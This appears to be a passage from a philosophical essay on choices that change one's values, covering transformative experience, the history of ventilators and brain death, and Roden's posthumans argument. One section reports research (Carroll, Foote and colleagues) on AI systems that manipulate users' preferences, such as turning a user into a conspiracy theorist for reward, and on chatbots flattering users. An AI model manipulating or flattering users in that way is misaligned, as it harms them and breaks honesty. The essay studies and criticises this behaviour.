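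Basing weights on shared values prevents an extreme later self from dominating the decision. If Fernando's weights were fixed, his retired self could always determine the choice by wanting the money intensely enough. Under Pettigrew's proposal, the retired self loses weight as its values move further from Fernando's present ones. But the weight depends only on how far the values move, not on whether they improve. A selfish person who could become generous would have to give the generous self less weight because it is so different. A future vampire self would presumably get very little weight for the same reason, whether or not vampires are right about how to live.

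### When the choice produces its own approval

Expecting to be glad you made a choice doesn't show that you should make it, so it can't be used to avoid the problem of weights. Pettigrew, building on work by Harman, illustrates this with the case of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. She will be glad of either choice, because she will love whichever child she has and be glad she didn't have the other one instead, but she obviously ought to wait. Pettigrew's rule favours waiting, since Deborah's present self prefers it and her two possible later selves would be equally satisfied.

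Brainwashing makes the problem more serious. A captor's truthful promise that a prisoner will be grateful afterwards gives the prisoner no reason to consent. Weighting the selves doesn't help, because the calculation is the same whether or not the changed self's 9 came from brainwashing.

Later approval is evidence that a change was good only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad one. If 90% of people approve after good changes of some kind and 30% after bad ones, a single favourable report triples the odds that the change was good. If 99% would approve either way, favourable reports are no evidence that the change was good, however many we collect. We would expect vampires to approve unanimously if being a vampire were wonderful, but also if the bite simply made people content, so their unanimity is less reassuring than it looks. Parents' mixed reports are better evidence in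 this respect, because they show that having a child doesn't guarantee approval of having one.

One way to separate good changes from bad ones is to ask whether people approve of the change afterward because they learned something. Someone who tries durian and likes it has discovered a fact about the tastes she already had. Vampires' approval should count with a human chooser if they have learned something that humans would also value if they knew it, but not if the bite has only changed what they value. Vampires claim to understand reality better, but a human can't check this, and vampires would be checking it with minds that the bite has changed.

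We could instead look at how the change came about. On Callard's account, an aspirant works towards new values for reasons she partly understands, whereas brainwashing bypasses her reasons. This is a real difference, but a recruit to a cult may also study hard and sincerely hope to become wiser. And some good changes are sudden. Pettigrew imagines Brenda, an atheist who finds God after standing in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. She has an accident on the way home and asks for a priest as she is dying. He contrasts her with Bill, a lifelong atheist who wants a priest only because he is terrified of death. Pettigrew thinks Brenda's values have changed and Bill's have not, since fear is interfering with Bill's choice. The contrast helps distinguish a new value from a moment of weakness, but successful brainwashing would produce a lasting change like Brenda's.

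Another test is whether the person wanted the new values beforehand. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, cares only about serious things but wishes he cared a little more about frivolous ones. If he spends time with a more light-hearted friend and changes, he gets the values he wanted. Someone brainwashed against their will fails this test. But Pettigrew doesn't let such wishes decide everything, because they could then override all of a person's other values, and a bigot who is happy to be a bigot would have no reason to change.

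Ordinary brainwashing fails all these tests, so the tests answer the claim that every change of values is equally suspect. They help much less with a sudden change that nobody asked for and that might be an improvement. To judge that change, the chooser would need to know which values are correct, and she is uncertain about that.

### AI systems that change what their users want

People who design AI systems to satisfy users face the same problem, because using a system can change what someone wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this formally. In the standard model of a system that learns from rewards, a fixed function scores each action, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total. The paper replaces the fixed function with a family of functions R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a is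 the action, s′ is the situation that follows, and θ is the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as s, and the user may score the same action differently after θ changes.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the system breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three. A policy that maximizes the total score over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

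They compared eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the user's preferences at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | By the user's preferences at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so it leaves even more room for manipulation |
| Initial reward | By the user's preferences at the start | Can lock in those preferences, or satisfy them at the cost of later misery |
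| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping users improve on those preferences, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but only allowing policies that leave their natural course unchanged | May permit little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the immediate reward alone | Can still reward influence that works at once, and makes the system less capable |
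| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which set is correct, and can push users away from it |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every possible version of the user considers at least as good as inaction, then rules out any that could be better for one version and worse for none | Often permits only inaction |

The initial, final and privileged objectives correspond, respectively, to the present, later and correct evaluative standards. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit to show that judging by the initial preferences can still give a reason to change them. Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that maximizes his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he scores every step at −10 once he is a poet.

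Carroll and colleagues argue that some existing systems already resemble these objectives. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time are close to real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. This training is close to final reward because an answer can influence people before they judge it, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

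Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably help. A system that plans only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, since the first step reduces reward by 100. But it may show users clickbait, which gets a click now and loses their trust later. Planning further ahead would discourage this, but it can also encourage changing people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues proved this for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best available without it, real-time reward will always favour the change over a long enough period, because the changed self's approval accumulates and outweighs the original self's objection.

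ParetoUD avoids this by giving every version of the user a veto. In the example where the present self's values are 5 and 2 and the changed self's are 1 and 9, a system using it couldn't make the change, because the present self prefers to stay. It would protect Bob, but it would also block a change that someone resists now and would rightly welcome later. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence on Bob look desirable. If so, no formula that uses only those numbers can distinguish education from manipulation.

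They reached these results while assuming that the designer knows all the preferences a user could have and how each action would change them. Real designers would have to estimate both, and however good their estimates were, they would still have to decide which preferences to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also apply to a society, with each reward function representing what its members collectively want at a given time. Under ParetoUD, an action would then be unacceptable if it was worse than inaction according to even one set of values the society might come to hold.

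## The mechanical ventilator: results no moral standard covered

Whole societies also adopt technologies that change how people judge the results. In 1952, doctors in Copenhagen began pumping air into the lungs of polio patients who could no longer breathe. The method saved many lives, and hospitals began using it for other conditions. It also kept some patients' hearts beating after their brains had stopped working. There was no moral or legal rule for deciding whether these patients were alive, and surgeons soon wanted to transplant their organs.

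### From the polio ward to the Harvard committee

By 27 August 1952, doctors in Copenhagen had diagnosed more than 3,000 people with polio. *Students Supporting Critical Care* (Wendel Garcia, Massarotto et al., 2020) reports that 31 of these patients had needed help with breathing and that 27 of them had died, about three days after admission. Blegdam Hospital, which treated the city's polio patients, had only seven respirators. According to the medical history *Bjørn Ibsen*, six to twelve patients with respiratory failure were arriving each day. The chief physician asked Ibsen, an anaesthetist, for ideas.

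Ibsen proposed cutting an opening in the windpipe and pushing air into the lungs by squeezing a bag. Many doctors doubted this because it contradicted accepted physiology. They blamed kidney failure for the high blood pressure and sweating of dying patients, whereas Ibsen thought the respirators moved too little air and let carbon dioxide build up. He tried his method on a dying 12-year-old girl, and it worked. About 600 nurses and 250 medical students then squeezed the bags for weeks, and mortality among such patients fell from 87% to 22%. (*The need for ventilators in the developing world* gives 25%.) By July 1954, a machine built near Bristol could do this work (*Respirator Research at Ham Green Hospital*).

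Before ventilators, someone whose brain stopped working also stopped breathing, and their heart stopped soon afterwards. A ventilator could keep them breathing and their heart beating. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher described such comatose patients in 1955 and recalled that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957, anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he answered that defining death was a matter for doctors. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel report in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that two American newspapers then drew opposite conclusions from his answer. One stressed that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep people alive, and the other stressed that they were permitted to withdraw artificial support.

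In 1959, the French physicians Mollaret and Goulon named the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. The clinical overview *Brain death* explains that their patient could not breathe unaided and had no brainstem reflexes or electrical activity in the brain.

Meanwhile, surgeons had performed the first successful kidney transplant in 1954. They accepted that vital organs could come only from the dead, but organs deteriorate quickly once blood stops flowing. A patient in *coma dépassé* had a beating heart and healthy organs. At a symposium in 1966, doctors and others disagreed about whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so merely to make transplants easier. When Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967, no law recognized brain death. *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation* describes how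 his team disconnected the donor's ventilator and waited for her heart to stop. They opened her chest only after her heart had shown no electrical activity for five minutes and a medical examiner had pronounced her dead.

In August 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a different rule, with the stated purpose of defining irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* summarizes the committee's tests. The patient must not respond to anything, must not move or breathe, and must have no reflexes. Doctors should confirm the result with a recording of the brain's electrical activity if they have the equipment.

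Critics have long suspected that the committee wanted more organs. *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers* takes this view, but acknowledges that the neurologist Eelco Wijdicks concluded from the committee's documents that transplantation was not the main motive. Some members wanted criteria that wouldn't hold back transplants. But one member, Robert Schwab, had been studying electrical signs of death since 1941, and the chairman, Henry Beecher, was mainly concerned with how to treat comatose patients. Doctors would have had to decide what to do for these patients even if nobody had wanted their organs.

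### A legal definition and its gaps

American states began writing the new criterion into law in different ways. In 1981, a national body that drafts model laws published the Uniform Determination of Death Act to replace these differing laws. Under the act, a person is dead if circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if all functions of the entire brain have. According to *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, the standard now applies across all fifty states with some variation. New Jersey lets people with religious objections insist on the older criterion, so a patient there can be legally alive in a condition that would otherwise count as legal death.

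The phrase "all functions" has caused trouble because some patients who meet every clinical test for brain death have brains that still regulate hormones. Neurologists' guidelines allow doctors to declare these patients dead, but the act, read literally, does not. *Defining Death Anew* recounts how the body responsible for the act began trying to revise it in 2020 and paused the attempt indefinitely in 2023. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes the competing proposals. One would change the law to permit a declaration of death despite hormonal activity. Another would count people as dead once they had permanently lost consciousness, unaided breathing and brainstem reflexes. Some physicians would abandon brain death and treat the tests as measuring only how the brain functions.

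A newer technique has raised doubts about the other half of the definition, the irreversible end of circulation. Doctors can now declare a donor dead because circulation has stopped, then restart blood flow inside the body to preserve the organs. Their ability to restart it raises the question of whether it had stopped irreversibly. *The Moral Life of Organs in an Age of Technological Innovation* (Blog of the APA, 2026) reports that the technique's wide use has revived old disputes about how to determine death.

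### The calculation someone could have made in 1952

The expected-value argument for Ibsen's method is short. Suppose that survival has a value of 1 and death a value of 0.

| Outcome | Value | Chance without the method | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient survives | 1 | 13% | 78% |
| Patient dies | 0 | 87% | 22% |
| Expected value | | 0.13 | 0.78 |

Nobody knew the 22% figure in advance, but the argument didn't depend on it. If Ibsen had expected 60% of his patients to die, the expected value would still have been 0.40, about three times the alternative. The treatment took the labour of several hundred nurses and students, but few people would have thought that outweighed a gain of that size.

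The table leaves out a patient with a beating heart and no brain function. By the standards of 1952, doctors would probably have counted this patient as a survivor, since the heart was still beating, and given the outcome a value of 1. Because the outcome would have fallen under a row that already had a value, the chooser would have had no blank row showing that there was an outcome they could not evaluate.

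Such patients came mainly from the use of ventilators for conditions other than polio, such as severe head injuries. Suppose that a hospital ventilates all sorts of patients, that the Copenhagen death rates still hold, and that 5% of patients end up in the new state, all of whom the table would have counted as survivors. If that state has a value of x, ventilation scores 0.73 + 0.05x, compared with 0.13 without it. The two are equal when x is −12, which would put the state twelve times as far below death as survival is above it. It is hard to see how an unconscious patient could be that badly off, even if we add the family's distress and the cost of the bed. The hospital could therefore justify buying ventilators without deciding whether a patient in that state was alive.

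The hospital could not justify its doctors' next step in the same way. If the patient is dead, turning off the ventilator harms nobody, and the organs might save three other people. If the patient is alive, a surgeon who removes the heart kills someone. Both descriptions fit the same body and the same test results. The rule that surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead was clear and nearly universally accepted, but surgeons couldn't apply it until someone had decided whether this patient was dead.

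### How a technology changes the standard

Philosophers of technology call this kind of development technomoral change. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, points out that new technologies can destabilize the norms people need to discuss whether those technologies are desirable. In the theory he developed with Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink, morality consists mostly of routines that people follow without noticing. When a technology disturbs a routine, people argue about the routine and may settle into a new one. The usual example is the contraceptive pill, which helped move public discussion of sex from chastity towards autonomy and privacy.

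Nickel and colleagues find this incomplete. People can swap one routine for another without much argument, as they do when they move to a new country. Yet a technology that nobody has used, such as a chip for selecting a child's characteristics, can deeply unsettle them. Nickel and colleagues think some changes are disruptive because people are uncertain which values apply and how. Doctors in the 1950s were unsure whether to describe some patients on ventilators as dead, and they couldn't decide how they should treat these patients without settling that first.

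This is different from being unsure which moral theory is right. Nickel and colleagues found no reference to moral theories in the debate over brain death, which was mostly about how to classify patients. Weighting theories by confidence would not have given the doctors an answer, because applying a theory that forbids killing still requires knowing who is alive. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, describes the ventilated patient as dead by the tests of breathing and brain activity but alive by heartbeat. People engineered the concept of "brain death" to restore the guidance they had lost.

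The uncertainty also affected people differently. Doctors had to decide whether to connect a ventilator and when to disconnect it, transplant surgeons worried about a different question, and comatose patients could not ask for anything. In each case that Nickel and colleagues studied, the confusion began well after the technology arrived, sometimes several years later, so someone who judged the ventilator by the first year's complaints would have missed all the ones that mattered. The confusion later faded among the people who used the technology, even where public controversy continued.

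All this complicates the claim that ventilators turned out well. A surgeon who removes a beating heart kills the patient by the standard most doctors held in 1952, but by the 1981 standard the patient may already be dead. Anyone who now counts heart transplants among the ventilator's benefits is using a standard that the ventilator helped to create.

Suppose that ventilating 1,000 patients saves 650 who would otherwise have died, and that ten others become donors whose organs save three people each. Under the later standard, the net gain is 680 lives. Under the earlier one, the ten donors are victims, so the net gain is 670 if rescues can offset killings. Someone who rejects such trade-offs would forbid the transplants but could still use the ventilators and save the 650. The case for the ventilator is good under either standard because people already valued most of its benefit.

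### Outcomes nobody has listed

The ventilator's planners had no moral rule for one outcome, and they also hadn't listed that outcome. Decision theorists call the failure to list it unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, say that a person is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision now, without more evidence or reflection. Unawareness therefore covers both ideas nobody has had and familiar ideas someone has forgotten. When Icelanders built their first hydropower plant in 1904, coal's effect on the climate was one of the best reasons to prefer hydropower, but it played no part in their decision.

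A list of outcomes can be incomplete in two ways. It may omit an outcome, so that discovering it *expands* the list, or it may lump together outcomes that differ in some important respect, so that discovering the difference *refines* an entry. Discovering the ventilated patient was a refinement for anyone who counted everyone with a beating heart as a survivor, and an expansion for anyone who thought the patient was neither properly alive nor properly dead.

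The obvious precaution is to add a catch-all outcome, "anything else", to the list. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this makes sense if the catch-all stands for every possibility the chooser has missed, because she would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities to define it, and she lacks that. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls against objections of this kind and argues that growing awareness consists in drawing finer distinctions, which standard probability theory can already handle. Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest catch-all that covers only what the chooser suspects she has left out and thinks she may later be able to specify.

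Even this modest entry has no obvious value. It can contain wonderful and terrible things, and the chooser doesn't know in what proportions.

Steele and Stefánsson show how to work out the value a person is implicitly using. In their example, a policy-maker is considering solar radiation management, a way of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. She prefers to go ahead under every possibility she has listed, but decides against it because of what she might have missed. Suppose that the listed possibilities have a total probability of 90% and that going ahead is better by 10 points under each. She must then think that the unlisted results of going ahead are more than 90 points worse than those of holding back, since a difference of exactly 90 would make the two options equal (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0). We can work this out from her choice without knowing whether she is right.

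They suggest using the past to set the catch-all's value. The policy-maker might make it negative because earlier large technologies had unforeseen bad side effects. This seems more sensible than the alternatives they reject, which are Paul's appeal to the value of discovery and a suggestion by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø that the value expresses how much a person generally likes surprises. A government's taste for surprises is a poor guide to the climate. But the value also depends on which past technologies the policy-maker considers, and may be positive for medical inventions but negative for industrial fuels.

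### How probabilities should change after a discovery

Once people discover a new possibility, they have to take some probability away from the old ones. Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for this called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are two possibilities that can't both be true, P is the person's probability before the discovery and P⁺ is her probability after it, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

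Suppose someone gives a project a 75% chance of success and a 25% chance of failure. She then learns of a third outcome and gives it a 20% chance. Under the rule, success falls to 60% and failure to 20%, so success is still three times as likely as failure. The rule is attractive because merely thinking of a new possibility does not seem like a reason to change one's mind about how the old ones compare.

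Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule because a new possibility can change what the existing evidence supports. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair and aren't just friends. Someone then suggests they may be planning a surprise party for you. Even before you find out whether this is true, an affair should look less likely compared with friendship, because you now have an innocent explanation for what you saw.

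The discovery of *coma dépassé* could have had the same effect. A doctor might take a patient's steady heartbeat as a sign that he will wake up, and think he is twice as likely to wake as to die without waking. If she then learns that a ventilator can keep a heart beating when the brain has stopped, the heartbeat becomes weaker evidence that he will wake, so she shouldn't keep the old ratio.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism could divide this into two steps. The doctor first becomes aware of the new state and keeps her ratio, and then she learns something from it and changes the ratio. Steele and Stefánsson reply that only the first step prompts the second, so the division seems designed to save the rule. They conclude that rationality imposes no general rule for revising probabilities after such a discovery. Even if there were one, the doctor couldn't have used it to judge how much it mattered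 to keep this patient's heart beating.

### Whether unlisted outcomes defeat altruistic arguments

Anthony DiGiovanni thinks that unawareness undermines impartial altruism, which gives weight to everyone an action affects, however distant. He developed the argument in a series of essays in 2025, and DiGiovanni (2026) restates it in *Cluelessness* as three premises. First, to prefer an action on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, who could add up all its consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect this idealized self to favor either action. Third, our understanding is that coarse, partly because we haven't thought of many of the consequences. It follows that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. This is a broader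 form of the cluelessness that Greaves described.

One objection is that the unlisted consequences cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one consequence should change what we expect of those still undiscovered. For example, someone who learned in 1959 that life support had blurred the boundary of death might reasonably expect further trouble from it, and so would no longer expect the remaining consequences to cancel out. Richard Ngo objects that everyday decisions also rest on crude models, yet nobody is clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni replies that a model is too crude when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in its details. He trusts intuitive comparisons when people understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar situations.

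Ibsen largely met both conditions for the question in front of him. He could explain why patients were dying, he had used the technique on other kinds of patients, and he would soon see whether it worked. Nobody in 1952 met either condition for the question of whether ventilators would make the world better overall, across all of time. DiGiovanni would not tell Ibsen to let the girl die, since compassion and ordinary duties can guide people even when total consequences can't. But he would deny that Ibsen could have justified saving her as the impartially better act. Critics such as Richard Chappell and Andreas Mogensen treat conclusions like this as a reason to reject the argument, because they think some actions are obviously better than others. DiGiovanni responds that no one can simply see how an enormous set of consequences adds up.

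Capable people missed an important consequence of the ventilator, as DiGiovanni's third premise would lead us to expect. But the known gains were so large that this consequence was far too small to reverse the decision. Whether a crude list of outcomes is good enough therefore depends on how bad the unlisted outcomes could plausibly be compared with the listed gains. We can often say something about this at the scale of a hospital. DiGiovanni's argument is strongest when the goal includes the whole future, because no known gain is large by comparison.

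His idealized self also has values that apply to every outcome it considers, an advantage the doctors of the 1950s would not have gained from knowing more. Steele and Stefánsson likewise take a person's basic values as given. Fisher could have had a complete account of his patients' brains and still not known whether to call them dead.

### Reasoning from one success

People were right to adopt the ventilator without knowing how to judge everything it would do. But their reason for adopting it required no new values, since parents in 1952 already wanted their children to survive polio. The ventilator is therefore a much weaker precedent for a technology whose main benefits are themselves hard to evaluate.

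Doctors could also correct their practice as they went. They connected patients to ventilators one at a time and could disconnect them, so a hospital that handled one patient badly could handle the next differently. Sixteen years passed between the Copenhagen epidemic and the Harvard report, and another thirteen before the model law. Throughout that time, the doctors arguing about the new patients were not in the new state themselves, and the ventilator had not changed their ability to argue. The ventilator therefore had option value that a sudden and irreversible change would have lacked.

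The delay was still a burden on doctors and families, who had to make decisions without a rule. Nickel's *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty* compares two views of whether such uncertainty harms people. On the first, it always does, because it prevents them from knowing what they owe each other. On the second, it does no harm if the innovation was "for the best" in historical perspective. The second view can't help anyone decide in advance, and people who apply it in hindsight may again judge the innovation by standards that it helped to produce.

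Precedents can also mislead because people tend to pick ones that ended well. Suppose half of all technologies with unforeseen moral consequences turn out well, and writers are four times as likely to use the good ones as examples. Then 80% of the examples will be successes. Steele and Stefánsson describe a similar piece of luck from 1920s Australia, where conservationists released a moth to destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. In the stylized version, the conservationists consider only whether the moth will eat the cactus, not whether it might also eat native plants. The moth destroyed the cactus. Other species that Australians introduced to control pests turned out much worse, and anyone who had reasoned from the moth alone would have released those too.

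## Posthumans: making them in order to judge them

The philosopher David Roden uses the word "posthumans" for descendants of present humans that technical change has made no longer human. They don't exist yet, and they might be so unlike us that nobody could evaluate their lives in advance. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) argued that people can judge posthumans only after some have appeared, and that people therefore have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves.

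Roden started from the work of the computer scientist Vernor Vinge. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. If humans can build a mind cleverer than their own, that mind can build a cleverer one still, and so on. This works only if improving the method produces better minds. Reproduction isn't like that, since, as David Chalmers remarked, better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies. Roden quotes Vinge's view that the resulting minds might be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

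Roden's argument requires only the possibility that technical change will turn some of our descendants into something that isn't human. It doesn't depend on Vinge's timetable, or even on superhuman intelligence. Natural selection has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and Roden sees nothing special about the present that would stop new forms from emerging again with technology involved.

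### The posthuman impasse

His argument has six steps:

1. Present technical work might eventually lead to posthumans.
2. People have a duty to assess what their technical work may bring about, especially when so much is at stake.
3. Posthumans might be so different from humans that nobody could assess them in advance.
4. Ignoring the possibility, and considering only the effects on humans, would be irresponsible.
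5. Once posthumans exist, people may be able to assess them.
6. People who want to assess posthumans therefore have an interest in making them or becoming them.

Roden calls the conflict in the first four steps the posthuman impasse. People ought to take posthumans into account, may be unable to, and can't responsibly leave them out. In an expected-value calculation, this means that the posthuman outcome has no assigned value, but omitting it isn't acceptable.

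Roden illustrates the difficulty with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents run an economy too fast for anyone with a continuous personal consciousness to take part in, and pulverize inhabited planets to put the material to more productive use. Readers know that this is dreadful because Stross wrote it that way, but people who met real posthumans would have no author to tell them. Roden adds that we can't even assume that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans, a thought that also appears in arguments for letting AI succeed humanity.

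### What makes a descendant posthuman

The impasse would be easy to escape if humans had an essence, a set of properties that anything must have to be human. If the capacity for moral choice were one of these properties, some posthumans would be beings that had lost it, and we could judge them by asking how bad that loss was.

Roden thinks that biology and the other sciences have no use for essences, so he defines posthumans by their independence instead. Humans live in a network of people, languages, cities, machines and domestic animals, and most parts of it depend on the others. He calls this network the Wide Human, and on his definition a pet or a toothbrush belongs to it as much as a person does. A being becomes posthuman when technical change allows it to leave the network and function on its own, which Roden calls disconnection. Its descendants are posthuman too. The artificial intelligence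 of 2013 didn't qualify, because people had to build it, maintain it and supply its power.

This definition leaves open what posthumans would be like. They could be altered humans, uploaded minds, synthetic organisms or machines, and they could be better or worse off than humans. Roden therefore avoids the charge of assuming an answer, but his definition can't help fill in the missing value.

### Minds without selves and thoughts without sentences

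One of his examples is a mind that doesn't experience itself as a lasting person. Vinge had speculated that very rich connections between brains might be incompatible with a self that persists through a life. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued that our kind of subjectivity depends on our senses and limbs being in a single body. A swarm of mobile units that formed one intelligence might therefore have experiences that belonged to nobody in particular.

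Familiar moral theories have trouble with such a mind. Liberals value a person's ability to form, revise and pursue her own idea of a good life. A being that can't experience itself as having a life that goes better or worse may have no such ability. A utilitarian could reply that pain is bad whether or not it belongs to a lasting self. This seems right, but it helps only if the swarm has experiences that we could recognize as pain or pleasure.

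His other main example is thought without language. Sentences can express the contents of human beliefs and desires, such as the belief that snow is white. Roden imagines technology that lets people share rich thoughts directly, without symbols. They might then stop using language and lose their capacity for such beliefs and desires. They would have lost one central capacity and gained another for which we have no concept. We couldn't call the change an enhancement without comparing the two.

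We can't assign a value in either example, but for different reasons. We don't know what thought without language is like, though someone who acquired it might tell us whether it was worth having. We may have a full description of the swarm and still find that "good for it" has no clear meaning.

### Whether posthumans are beyond evaluation in principle

Roden denies that posthumans must remain beyond our understanding. He expects disconnection to be emergent, meaning that nobody could work out its results from the starting conditions without letting the process run. In an earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, he allowed that a simulation might predict the results, but only one so powerful that running it might itself set off a singularity. Once people had watched one disconnection, though, they could start to predict others like it. The technology that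 made posthumans might also make go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways and explain each side to the other.

His stronger argument again rests on rejecting essences. A being that humans could never interpret would have to lie beyond some necessary limit on human understanding. He says that if there is no human essence, there is no such limit.

This argument is too quick. On Roden's view, dogs have no essence either, and they still can't learn calculus. He can answer that a suitably altered dog might learn it, just as a suitably altered human might understand posthumans. But then the one who understands is the altered human, whose values may also have changed in the process. Transformative experience raises the same difficulty, but here it might affect everyone who was in a position to judge.

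*Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) made Roden's own claim harder to defend. It describes "hyperplastic" agents, which can alter any detail of their own structure without losing the ability to do so again. If a mind depends on its physical state but nobody can infer one from the other, such an agent could never predict what it would believe or want after altering itself. Concepts such as belief and desire would be useless to it, and humans couldn't use them to interpret it. Roden treats hyperplasticity as an ideal limit that may be impossible in worlds like ours, but he concedes that his theory gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has happened. If people might fail to notice that posthumans had arrived, making posthumans wouldn't guarantee people a chance to judge them.

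Understanding posthumans also differs from evaluating them, as it did with ventilated patients. A go-between might explain exactly how a swarm's experiences worked without helping us judge whether they were good for anyone. An explanation would be enough to evaluate posthumans who turned out to suffer or flourish in familiar ways, but it might not be enough for the ones that gave rise to the impasse.

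### Creating in order to find out

Even if people could evaluate posthumans after making them, that wouldn't mean they should make them. Roden concludes only that people have an interest in making them, which other interests could outweigh. The duty he describes is also conditional. People have to assess what they bring about, so they can meet the duty by bringing about nothing they can't assess. Similarly, the duty to keep promises doesn't give anyone a reason to make more promises.

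In his earlier abstract, Roden wrote more bluntly that refusing to engineer posthumans would be "an uninformed rejection" of their value. That is true, but creating them would be just as uninformed, because the creators would get their information only after they had acted. We can calculate what that information would be worth to them. Suppose that people would later judge the result to be worth either +100 or −100, with equal probability, and that creating nothing is worth 0. Suppose also that in one version of the choice, the creators can reverse a bad result for a total loss of 20, including any harm done in the meantime.

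| | Judged good (1/2) | Judged bad (1/2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Create, with no way back | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Create, and reverse a bad result | +100 | −20 | 40 |

People learn the same thing in the last two rows, but the information is worth 40 when they can act on it and nothing when they can't. Reversal also lowers how likely a good result must be for creation to be worthwhile, from above one half to above one in six.

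Reversal might also fail. If an attempt reduces the value by 20 whether or not it succeeds, and it succeeds half the time, a bad result is worth −70 on average and the expected value of creating posthumans drops from 40 to 15.

Reversing the creation of posthumans would be especially problematic. On Roden's definition, posthumans can function without the human network, so humans may be unable to control them. Even if humans could control them, reversal might involve killing them or forcibly changing them back. If they had moral standing, this might be a worse wrong than creating them.

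The table also contains a more basic mistake if we read it as a calculation people could make today. By hypothesis, present standards give posthumans no value, so the +100 and the −100 must come from whoever judges them later. Suppose that unaltered humans who came to understand the results would give the good one +100 and the bad one −100, while people who had become posthuman would give both +100. If the posthumans decide whether to reverse the change, they never will, and the expected value by the unaltered humans' standard is back to 0.

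This counts against Roden's preference, in the earlier abstract, for becoming posthuman over watching others do so. He thought that people who became posthuman could shape posthuman life, whereas witnesses would be passive. But a witness keeps the values with which she made the choice, even if she has trouble understanding what she sees, whereas someone who becomes posthuman may understand it perfectly but have lost the values that would have made her object.

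In his later paper, Roden accepted much of this. Posthuman prospects, he wrote, can be "identified or evaluated only by bringing them about", so nobody can deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting the decision. He also concluded that a society can't simply put the matter to a vote, because the change would alter who was entitled to vote. His account describes the problem well, but it weakens the claim that creating posthumans would let *us* assess them.

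### The precautionary principle

An obvious reply to Roden is that people should avoid a step that might end in disaster. Under the precautionary principle, in its various versions, those who want to do something that could cause extensive harm bear a heavier burden of proof than those who want to prevent it. Nobody could show in advance that a disconnection would go well, so attempting one seems to violate the principle.

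Roden answers that the principle is either too strict to follow or too weak to forbid this. The strictest version rules out any technology whose distant effects are at all uncertain. That would rule out nearly every decision about technology, including the decision to give one up, because people depend on technical systems and abandoning them could be disastrous too. A reasonable version requires some evidence of possible harm before people have to hold back. But if disconnection is emergent, nobody will have that evidence until the technology is nearly ready to cause it. He compares this to nineteenth-century logic. Boole and Frege developed formal languages that programming languages later drew on, and no forecaster of the time could have predicted the consequences.

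Roden returned to the argument at book length in *Posthuman Life*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that precaution presupposes a control over technology that people don't have. Techniques developed in one field spread to others without anyone planning it, so people will probably identify the dangerous ones too late.

Roden is right about the strictest version, and the point about late warnings is serious for anyone who wants to ban particular technologies. But the same ignorance undermines his own proposal. If nobody can tell which technologies lead to posthumans, nobody can set out to make posthumans. Boole, for example, wasn't trying to create the computer industry. If people do know enough to aim at making posthumans, they also know enough to flag the projects with that aim.

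In his earlier abstract, Roden also argued that precaution makes sense only when people know the worst case, which they can't know for posthumans. But he accepts that some disconnections could quickly kill every human, and people can evaluate that outcome by present standards. A bad enough outcome of known value can justify caution even if there are worse ones that nobody has imagined.

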